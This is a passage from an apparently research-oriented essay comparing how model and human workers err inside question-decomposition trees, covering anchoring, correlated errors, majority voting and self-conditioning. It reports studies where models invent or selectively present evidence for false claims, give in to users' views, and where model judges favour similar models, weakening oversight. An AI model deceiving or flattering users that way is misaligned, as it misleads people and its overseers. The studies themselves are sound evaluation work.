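In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions did not save time. On the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may account for some of the difference.

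People who saw the model's suggestions felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it, because people who saw suggestions failed basic comprehension checks about as often as those who saw none. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, the model's measured performance rose significantly. The questions were subjective, with several plausible answers, and anchoring may well be weaker where a person can easily check the model's answer, as with a sum.

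In an experiment that compares people with models, a node where a person edits a model's draft belongs to neither group, because the editor's action depends on the draft as well as the workspace. Suppose a person working alone would agree with the model at 70% of nodes, and an editor keeps the draft in half of the remaining cases. Counting edited nodes as the person's work would then raise measured agreement to 85%, even though the model is no better at predicting people. Counting them as the model's work would be just as misleading, because it would credit the model with the person's corrections.

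To avoid anchoring, the person can answer before seeing the model's draft. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset for classifying speakers, used this order for that reason, and the model's output still helped to find labels that people had missed. The first answer can then count as human work and the draft as model work, with the revised answer recorded separately. This takes at least as much of the person's time as working alone, so it makes sense for nodes that will serve as evidence about people. It makes much less sense when the only aim is a cheap, correct answer.

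## How a single model worker errs differently from a person

A person and a model can each be wrong at 5% of nodes, but at different ones. This affects which of them should work at a given node. It matters even more when a model stands in for a person in an experiment, because answering correctly where the person would have been wrong then also counts as an error.

### Judging a step

The most detailed record of people's mistakes at single nodes is Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the movie-review experiment mentioned earlier. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

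Each judge saw one step but not the review. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the main claim would be true if all its subclaims were. They answered with a probability. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought built arguments about 51 reviews, and 49 of them had at least four judgments for every step. Those 49 received 2,722 judgments across three versions of each argument.

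| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so these results are modest. They are also best-case figures, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data.

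Judges often disagreed about whether the same step was likely to be valid. Ought gave no single figure for this disagreement, but applying different cut-offs to the same judgments gives some idea of its size. Accuracy on the full arguments was 67% when a step passed if its near-lowest judgment was above 29%, and 55% when a step passed if its median judgment was above 75%.

People also leaned towards yes, with an average judgment above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. Averaging would therefore have let more bad steps through, and the best rule for the full arguments relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge.

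Under a rule between those two extremes, judges accepted 9 false claims. In 8 of these cases, they missed that part of the claim had no support. But some errors would have been hard for anybody to avoid. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but not from any short quote. A model with the same workspace would have had the same problem.

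Models can also be biased towards answering yes. Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, repeated a study in which 68 French speakers had looked for newly invented words or meanings in sentences, this time using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model found 98.5% of the new words and meanings, compared with 91% for the people. But it also reported one in 23% of the sentences that contained none. The original study gave no human figure for those sentences.

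Ferrazzo suspects that training to be a helpful assistant made the model prefer positive answers. The prompt also had a large effect. With two worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, accuracy on the ordinary sentences rose to 99%, while detection fell to 94%. A person running a tree could make that change in minutes, whereas Ought's judges needed training and feedback.

The model also did not reproduce the pattern that the study was about. People found some kinds of new word harder to spot than others, but the model spotted nearly all of them, so its results would have led a linguist to reject the original hypothesis.

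Ought published its judgments, so anybody could give models the same 207 steps from the full arguments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance, which shows that they brought no useful knowledge of the reviews. A model, however, may well have read Ebert's reviews in training, and it could then judge a step using text that the workspace was supposed to hide.

### Splitting a question

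The experts in Ought's experiment divided claims into subclaims, which is a version of splitting. They had read the whole review and knew what the experiment was for, but still made many mistakes. Judges rejected 12 true claims under the middling rule, and the experts' errors contributed substantially to 8 of those rejections. For example, some subclaims were more specific than necessary, so a judge could reject one even though the main claim was true.

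Other material was hard to split. If a review shows that a film is innovative by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, no short quote gives the same impression. Ought listed ambiguous or indirect evidence as a cause in 6 of the 12 cases and expected larger trees to help.

People also need practice at doing only a small part of a task. In Ought's Relay project, strangers worked on a puzzle one after another, and their instinct was to get as far as they could alone. Ought found that participants needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave things in good order for the next person.

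Models sometimes delegate too much and sometimes too little. Qwen3-Coder delegated almost everything until its prompt included a warning against this, while Moonshot had to reward its orchestrator for delegating at all. GPT-5.2 also did better on long reasoning problems when people gave it hints about how to divide them.

There is less evidence about how well current models plan large projects, partly because people still do much of the planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was a small part of what OpenAI's agents did for its researchers. This could mean the agents plan badly, or that researchers prefer to plan for themselves. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

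### Answering a question directly

A leaf is a node whose worker answers without asking sub-questions. People often get leaves wrong because they never knew the answer or have forgotten it. Models know far more than people, and researchers noticed early that this makes them poor imitations of people.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tried to repeat four classic experiments with models in place of the participants. They simulated each person by giving the model a name such as "Ms. Olson" and having it complete a record of what she did. In three of the experiments, larger models behaved more like people than smaller ones did. One of these was a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which 26 of 40 real participants (65%) gave electric shocks up to the maximum, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants.

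In the fourth experiment, simulated people estimated quantities such as the number of bones in an adult human. Real people's guesses vary widely, although the median guess of a large group is often close. But with the most heavily trained models, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspected it came from training models to be truthful, because the earlier GPT models did not seem to have the problem.

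Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same distortion. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used 71,789 answers that Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to reading questions. The pupils answered 69% correctly. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may not always be right, scored between 96% and 98.5%. The gap would be smaller for Ought's participants, who were skilled adults.

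Models still make mistakes at leaves, and some closely resemble human ones. *VArsity* (2025), a study of power engineering courses, tested models on newly written problems, which they could not have memorised. It concludes that the logical errors of recent models may often be similar to those of students. A model can therefore make human-like mistakes on problems that are hard for it and almost none on problems that are hard only for people.

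### Combining sub-answers

A worker who combines sub-answers has to check that together they support the conclusion. In one of Ought's arguments, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading, and the subclaims didn't show that the excitement was about the politics. Judges accepted the argument because each subclaim sounded relevant and they assumed the connection between them.

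Models can make the same kind of leap while assembling their own evidence. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) read 240 responses in which one of two open models, GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B, supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model presented evidence selectively, left out evidence against the claim or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article supporting the claim. Small factual errors early in the reasoning often led to a wrong conclusion that was still coherent and confidently stated.

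These percentages describe only failures, so they don't show how often a model combines evidence badly. They do suggest a practical difference between the people in Ought's experiment, who overlooked a gap, and the models, which sometimes filled one with material they had not been given. A parent node can check for invented material if every statement in an answer has to cite a sub-answer, but that check won't reveal a gap that nobody has noticed.

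### Noticing that a question is ill-posed

People often write questions that should not be answered as they stand, because they have several meanings or assume something false. Ought's experts were supposed to choose claims that were clearly true or clearly false, but an ambiguous main claim contributed to 5 of the 12 wrong rejections. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. As a result, a task can be ill-posed even if the model could carry out every reading of it.

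Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the question itself, the models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

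The 60% to 80% is less impressive than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. But it shows that failing to notice ambiguity doesn't fully explain why the models rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful. The models asked even less often when given background passages, which is worrying for trees because most workspaces contain some supporting text.

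The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on longer tasks, with more mixed results. When the goal was missing or unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. An agent that doesn't know what to avoid usually carries on, and this is harder to catch in a tree than an incomplete task because the parent receives an answer that looks finished.

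Models also often fail to dispute false assumptions in the questions they are given. Sathyanathan and colleagues wrote five questions about each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. The mildest asked whether the claim was true. The others expressed increasing belief in it, and the strongest demanded an article with citations to support it. Across all five kinds, models with reasoning turned on failed to dispute 26% to 42% of the false claims. With the strongest wording, they failed to dispute 37% to 70%.

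Sub-questions often contain assumptions of this kind. A worker who has guessed that a reviewer disliked a film's ending might ask, "Why did the reviewer dislike the ending?" The worker who answers sees only that question and perhaps a few quotes. If that worker is a model, it may well supply reasons, which the parent will then take as confirmation of the guess. Asking "What did the reviewer think of the ending?" avoids the problem.

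Telling models to challenge assumptions can make them worse at answering questions whose assumptions are true. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several methods for this on four sets of questions and found this effect consistently. Overall accuracy also fell when the mix of questions was realistic. The main cause was a fact-checking step that rejected assumptions just because it could not verify them. A worker in a narrow workspace can verify very little, so the problem could be worse in a tree.

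A better approach may be to train models to ask useful questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) does this for software tasks, using rewards based on which missing information affects success and which questions a user can answer. In a tree, the worker could simply reply that the question has two readings, and the parent, which has the context behind the question, could choose one.

### Reporting doubt

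Ought's judges answered with a probability, so they had to report their doubt. They were still too generous to false claims. They were also less certain than the experts who had read the whole review, which was reasonable because they had seen much less. Their doubt was useful too, because one low judgment could expose a bad step that the others had passed.

A model's final answer often omits uncertainty that appears in its reasoning. In 57% of the 240 failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues examined, the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty, but the model still supported the false claim. A parent node normally receives only the final answer, so this uncertainty would be lost. Passing the reasoning up would preserve it but make the parent's workspace much longer.

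Reasoning also made several models more likely to take a side on claims that were partly true and partly false, where the right response was to take neither. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on these claims fell from 18.5% to 5.0%, and GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 25.7% to 7.9%. Two Qwen models improved slightly, but only to 7% and 9%. Reasoning raised every model's overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, so a tree builder who looked only at overall accuracy would turn reasoning on and might not notice that the workers had almost stopped giving mixed verdicts.

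Asking for a number, as Ought did, is an obvious remedy, but it works much better for some models than for others, as the previous section showed.

### Changes in wording

A person will usually recognise the same question in two different forms. Aher and colleagues described the models of their time as highly sensitive to wording. Newer models generally do much better on text.

| Test | Models | Result of rewording |
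|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts, 10 pairs of scenarios | Five model families | Same verdict for 90% to 100% of pairs |
| Which of two things to deal with first, 262 prompts | Four models | No statistically reliable shift |
| Whether AI could affect a work task, 1,000 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Same label for 84% to 89% of tasks |

The first row comes from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) and covers only ten pairs, too few for a precise rate. In the middle row, from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), the overall rate of a behaviour stayed about the same, but individual answers could still have changed in both directions. The last row comes from the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which reworded the instructions but kept the tasks the same. Most of the changed labels moved only to a neighbouring level, and some of those labels might have changed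 without any rewording, because model output varies between runs.

A model can also give the same wrong answer however a question is worded. *PersistBench* (2026) measures how often models with stored memories about a user give in to that user's views. On a subset of 50 examples, Gemini 3 Pro gave in every time and GPT-5.2 did so 52% of the time, and rewording the examples changed neither figure. Asking a sub-question in three ways and comparing the answers would not reveal this kind of error.

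*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score how well it followed an instruction. Within a model family, larger models tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording, and reasoning did not reliably reduce this sensitivity. Few decomposition trees involve robots, but many use a model to score other workers' answers, and testing such a scorer with reworded questions would be sensible.

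### Asking a model to make human mistakes

If models are too accurate to stand in for people, telling them to be less accurate mostly fails. *StudentSim* (2026) discusses a "competence paradox", in which a capable model told to act as a partly informed learner reverts to reasoning well and being helpful.

Adding random errors to a model does not make it better at predicting people's answers. Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. A model that is always right agrees with that person 70% of the time. A model that gives wrong answers to a random 30% of the questions matches the person's score but agrees with them only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). To predict the person's answers better, the model has to be wrong about the same questions as the person.

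Balog and Bakken tried to do this by limiting what the model could see. In one version, the model read the text and wrote down at most four facts. The program then removed the text, and the model answered every question from those facts. In the other, the model saw the question first and picked two relevant facts. The table shows how far each method's average score was from the pupils' average, and how closely its success rates on individual questions correlated with theirs (1 is a perfect correlation).

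| Who answered | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3, told to act as a pupil | 27.9 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3, four facts from the text | 3.7 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3, two facts for each question | 23.8 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4, told to act as a pupil | 28.7 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, four facts from the text | 12.9 | 0.22 |

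Limiting the model to four facts brought Llama's average score close to the pupils' average, but the model still missed different questions from the pupils. Even the best correlation with the pupils' results was only slightly higher than that of random guessing. Guessing probably did so well because questions that are hard to guess, such as those with several boxes to tick, were also hard for the pupils.

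When Balog and Bakken dropped facts at random instead of letting the model keep the important ones, the results were about as good, so the amount of information mattered more than which facts were kept. A narrow workspace in a tree limits information in much the same way. A model that sees 400 characters at a node may therefore err more like a person than a model that sees everything does. But the workspace limits only the text the model sees. The answers to these reading questions were in the text, whereas a model asked about the size of a blue whale would still have all its background knowledge.

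Models can struggle to reproduce even one particular mistake. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), one model solved 92.4% of mathematics questions but reproduced a student's wrong answer only 66.3% of the time. Another solved 74.1% but reproduced the student's wrong answer only 40.6% of the time. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found a trade-off between variety and realism. Models could produce many different errors on harder tasks, but not all were errors that students make.

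Models that simulate people also tend to abandon mistakes too readily. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven models play a student who had given a wrong answer and then received feedback from a teacher. A real student should be more likely to change their mind when the feedback addresses their misunderstanding, but the models changed their answers at high and nearly equal rates whatever the feedback was. A simulated worker like this would correct itself after almost any challenge, which would make a tree of models seem much better at repairing errors than a tree of people.

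Many nodes have no single right answer, and the aim at those nodes is to reproduce a range of opinions. Information about real people seems to help. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) bases its simulations on people's detailed reports about themselves. For a tree, that would mean interviewing the intended workers first, which costs less than staffing the tree but more than writing a prompt.

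### Uneven ability

A model's success varies a great deal from task to task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures this variation in work that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run models and serve them to users.

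Both are technical jobs at the same company, so a manager might have expected an agent good at one to be fairly good at the other. People are uneven too, as the Relay puzzles showed, but different people in a tree have different strengths. A tree that calls one model everywhere has the same weak spots at every node, which leads to the correlated errors covered in the next section.

These estimates don't compare the agents with people on the same tasks, and researchers presumably gave the agents work they thought suitable. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated over that period.

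Tree builders should measure a model's success rate separately for each kind of node, because the average can be far from the rate for any one kind. A model that succeeds at 79% of one kind and 25% of another averages 52% if the two are equally common.

### Which differences shrink as models improve

Better models should make fewer mistakes caused by lack of knowledge or skill, which probably explains part of the rise from 23% to 46%. Models have also become less sensitive to wording on most text tasks. If the aim is a correct answer, these differences matter less every year.

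A more capable model can be worse at predicting people. In Balog and Bakken's tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%, while the less capable Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 97.2%, which was closer to the pupils' lower scores.

Other differences seem to come from what training rewards. They include answering unclear questions, agreeing with an assumption, and leaving doubt out of the final answer. Greater capability alone may not remove them, because the model often already has the relevant information. Su and Cardie's models could identify many ambiguous questions, and the models in the presupposition study often expressed doubt before ignoring it. The work on clarifying questions suggests that different rewards can change these behaviors.

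The evidence that assistant training is the cause is mostly indirect. Aher and colleagues, Ferrazzo, and Su and Cardie all suggest it as an explanation, but none compared the same model before and after assistant training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) comes closer by studying models trained only to predict text. These models reproduce many typical human errors and mistaken methods, though usually less often than people do. They also have trouble ignoring their own knowledge, so assistant training can't fully explain the excess accuracy.

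The same work proposes pairing such a model with a second one that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know each fact. If the estimate is 30%, the system lets the first model use the fact 30% of the time. This would give the first model gaps in knowledge where a person would tend to have them, provided the estimates are good, which requires data on what real people know.

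## How errors spread and combine in a tree

The effect of a mistake at one node depends on what the nodes above do with it. Take an earlier example, the question of which school that Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date. Suppose the worker who lists his schools includes one he never attended. Three things can happen next:

- The parent catches the mistake, perhaps because the school opened after Rutherford died, and asks again.
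- The parent passes the mistake on by copying the list into its own answer.
- The parent builds on the mistake by asking when that school opened and comparing the date with the others.

A mistake that the parent builds on is the hardest to detect, because every later answer can be correct. Five workers could vote on the opening date and all be right, and the tree's final answer could still be the wrong school. Some mistakes happen not to affect the final answer. If the extra school is older than the others, it doesn't change which one is newest.

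### How much a parent has to catch

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this with n independent sub-tasks, each wrong with probability p. The combined result is wrong if any error survives. If the combiner catches and repairs a share d of the errors, the chance of a wrong result is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

The same formula applies level by level to a tree. Suppose every question splits in two, the tree has ten levels above the leaves, 1% of leaf answers are wrong, and parents add no mistakes.

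| Share of errors each parent repairs | Chance that the root is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | about 1% |
| 70% | under 0.01% |

While errors are rare, each level multiplies the error rate by about b(1 − d), where b is the number of sub-questions per node and d is the fraction of sub-answer errors that the parent repairs. The error rate so grows with depth unless parents repair at least 1 − 1/b of these errors. This threshold is 50% in a binary tree and 90% in a tree with ten sub-questions per node.

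Some answers are much easier to check than others. Ought gave the example of a Sudoku, where confirming a solution takes far less work than finding one. To check an answer, the parent also needs the relevant information in its workspace. In the basic recursive model of Yang and colleagues, a parent that resumes work has the sub-answer but not the text of the sub-question, so it could easily fail to notice that the sub-answer addresses a slightly different question. They also describe a variant that keeps the sub-question in the workspace.

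### Voting with independent and shared errors

Another way to stop errors is to give the same node to several workers and take the majority answer. Suppose five workers are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

If all five workers fail together on 4% of questions, each must err independently on 6.25% of the remaining questions to keep its total error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong about 4.2% of the time.

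| | Independent errors | All fail together on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| One worker is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Two given workers are both wrong | 1% | 4.4% |
| The majority of five is wrong | 0.86% | 4.2% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.002% | 5.4% |
| 100 majority votes are all right | 42% | 1.4% |

Even with a thousand workers voting at every node, the second tree would keep its shared 4% error rate, and its chance of getting all 100 nodes right would be only 1.7%.

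Shared errors also undermine a natural rule for hybrid trees, which is to send a node to a person whenever the models disagree. In the second column, about 95% of the wrong majorities are unanimous, so the rule would not send those nodes to a person.

A tree builder can find out which column is closer to the truth by running two workers on the same questions, with known answers, and counting how often both are wrong. Testing each worker separately wouldn't distinguish the columns, because the error rate would be 10% in both cases.

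The calculation assumes that wrong workers all give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If three workers give three different wrong answers, the two who are right can still win the vote.

### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

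| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models guessed among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. The regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions both got wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Choosing workers from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

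People who don't know the answer presumably also choose the same wrong option more often than random guessing would predict, because exam writers deliberately include tempting ones. The 60% figure therefore shows that wrong votes from different models often reinforce each other, but not that models share more mistakes than people do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. This is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, is:

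(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and can factor in the probability a model gives each option. For yes-or-no questions with definite answers, any two of the workers who fail together on 4% of questions would score 0.375.

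Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind most trees use.

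Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier. As models become more accurate, voting may still produce better answers, but it will probably remove a smaller share of their mistakes.

### Figures for people

The available figures for people mostly measure how often they agree, whether or not they are right. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), three crowd workers labelled each example, and their agreement was close to chance. Different models gave the same label 62.9% of the time. Research cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

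Workers who often disagree can still share errors. Careless workers disagree a lot, and a vote can average out their slips, but it can't correct the answer to a question that most people misread. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 165 crowd workers in the United States on texts that other people or models had already labelled. Two workers were 14 percentage points more likely to give different labels to the texts that models agreed on least than to the texts that models agreed on most. They were also 10 points more likely to differ on texts that had split the earlier human labellers than on texts those labellers had agreed on unanimously. People and models therefore find some of the same texts ambiguous.

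Models and human workers can also make the same mistakes. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) finds signs of this in a task that involved labeling the purpose of messages in a dialogue. Models and crowd workers tended to choose the same wrong labels, so scoring the models against the crowd's labels made them look more accurate than they were.

The judges in Ought's movie-review experiment also shared a bias towards accepting steps. Adding more judges to the average would not have removed it.

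None of this gives a human figure to compare with the 60% on Helm. To get one, researchers would have to give people the same multiple-choice questions and count how often two people who are both wrong pick the same option.

### Do people and models catch different mistakes?

A parent is unlikely to catch a mistake it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

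Goel and colleagues found the same problem when a model judged written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges tested favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

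If the workers are models, this is a reason to have a person check them, or at least a model with different weaknesses. People may have the same problem with one another's work. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters tend to prefer candidates with skills similar to their own. A human parent may therefore be worse than a model at catching typically human mistakes.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on which errors a model catches. In one of the paper's designs, an orchestrator checked the other agents' work before combining it.

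| Type of error | Baseline rate | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out facts established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% |

The orchestrator helped least with numerical errors, presumably because a slightly wrong figure is hard to tell from a right one without recalculating it. A careful person would probably miss many of these errors too, but a short program would catch most of them.

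These studies didn't compare people and models as parents. The direct test would be to give both the same faulty sub-answers and see which ones each rejects. The evidence on shared mistakes suggests that they would reject different but overlapping sets, with the most overlap where the question itself is ambiguous.

### Voting at every step: MAKER

The million-move Towers of Hanoi run, described earlier, is the best demonstration of voting inside a long process. Meyerson and colleagues call their system MAKER. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and handled each move as follows:

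1. Give a fresh model call the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Ask for the next move and the position it leads to.
2. Discard the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. Count each remaining response as a vote.
4. Stop when one answer is three votes ahead of every other answer, and pass the new position to the next step.

With only two possible answers, and a probability p that each vote is right, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is:

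1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For the workers who are independently wrong 10% of the time, collecting votes until one answer leads by three reduces the error to 0.14% and takes 3.7 votes on average. This is more accurate than always asking five workers and uses fewer votes, because the system collects extra votes only when the answer is in doubt. The chance of getting 100 nodes right rises from 42% to 87%. But if the workers all fail together on 4% of questions, that chance is still only 1.6%.

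Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. The model's error rate was about 1 in 1,000, so a run with one call per move would almost certainly have included a mistake. With a lead of three votes and independent errors, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

Keeping the cost low depends on small steps. If each call made m moves, two responses would count as the same vote only if all m moves matched. If each move is correct with probability p, the whole response is correct with probability pᵐ, so the expected cost grows exponentially with m.

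### The errors that voting nearly missed

In a trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on each of 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This was encouraging, but 10,000 steps are too few to reveal a shared error that occurs once in 100,000. In the full run, some steps had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason.

Discarding suspect responses helped with these steps. The error rate rose to roughly 10% for responses longer than about 700 tokens, because the model had usually become confused and was reasoning in circles. These responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but removing them, along with badly formatted ones, reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. An earlier version of the program had tried to repair bad formatting, which kept more confused answers in the vote.

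The hardest step needed 18 votes. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, so the last number was the top disk. In the incorrect sample responses for this step, the model read one peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg.

The wrong votes were split between two answers that made this same move but wrote disk 13 at different ends of the list. MAKER required exact matches, so it counted them separately. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted the wrong votes together, and the result would have been closer. Both resulting positions also broke the rule against putting a larger disk on a smaller one, so a simple legality check would have rejected them.

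### Why the Towers of Hanoi suit this method

The prompt stated a complete strategy, and each step required only the current position and the last move. All the steps were similar, and their answers were short enough to compare exactly. The experimenters knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate cheaply and choose the lead before paying for the full run.

Most questions in a decomposition tree lack some of these features. Two good summaries of a passage will rarely match word for word, so voting needs a way to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. If the model consistently misunderstands a question, voting makes the wrong answer more certain.

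Choosing the split is harder still, because there may be several good ones. Meyerson and colleagues made a start on this with long multiplication. Some model calls proposed ways to split the problem, and others voted on the proposals. There were also votes on the answers and on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and reached 95% on six-digit ones. This is closer to what Ought wanted from a tree, but multiplication can be split in well-known ways and its answers are easy to compare.

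### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

MAKER starts every step in a fresh context, which avoids another way for errors to spread. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

A model with a constant 1% error rate per step would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. In the experiment, however, the error rate rose as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

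To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and tested it on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

Larger models performed much better with a long history of correct answers. The biggest, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after 100 turns, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Taking a majority vote at each turn improved a smaller model only slightly, and instructions to recheck earlier work had mixed results.

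Self-conditioning did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that didn't reason, removing older turns from the context helped. Most leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning may matter mainly for the cheap, fast calls at the bottom of a tree.

Longer agent tasks show a similar pattern. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating a mistake or planning around a false belief about their progress. The estimate is rough because it is often unclear which steps were wrong.

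Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice, but they did not test any human workers. People also get tired and careless, so a fair comparison would need human workers to do the same hundred additions.

Each node of a tree has a clean workspace, which limits self-conditioning. In Yang and colleagues' design, a child's false starts can't influence the parent, but the parent can't inspect the child's reasoning either. It is unclear whether wrong sub-answers from other workers affect a parent the way its own past errors do, because Sinha and colleagues altered only replies that appeared to be the model's own.

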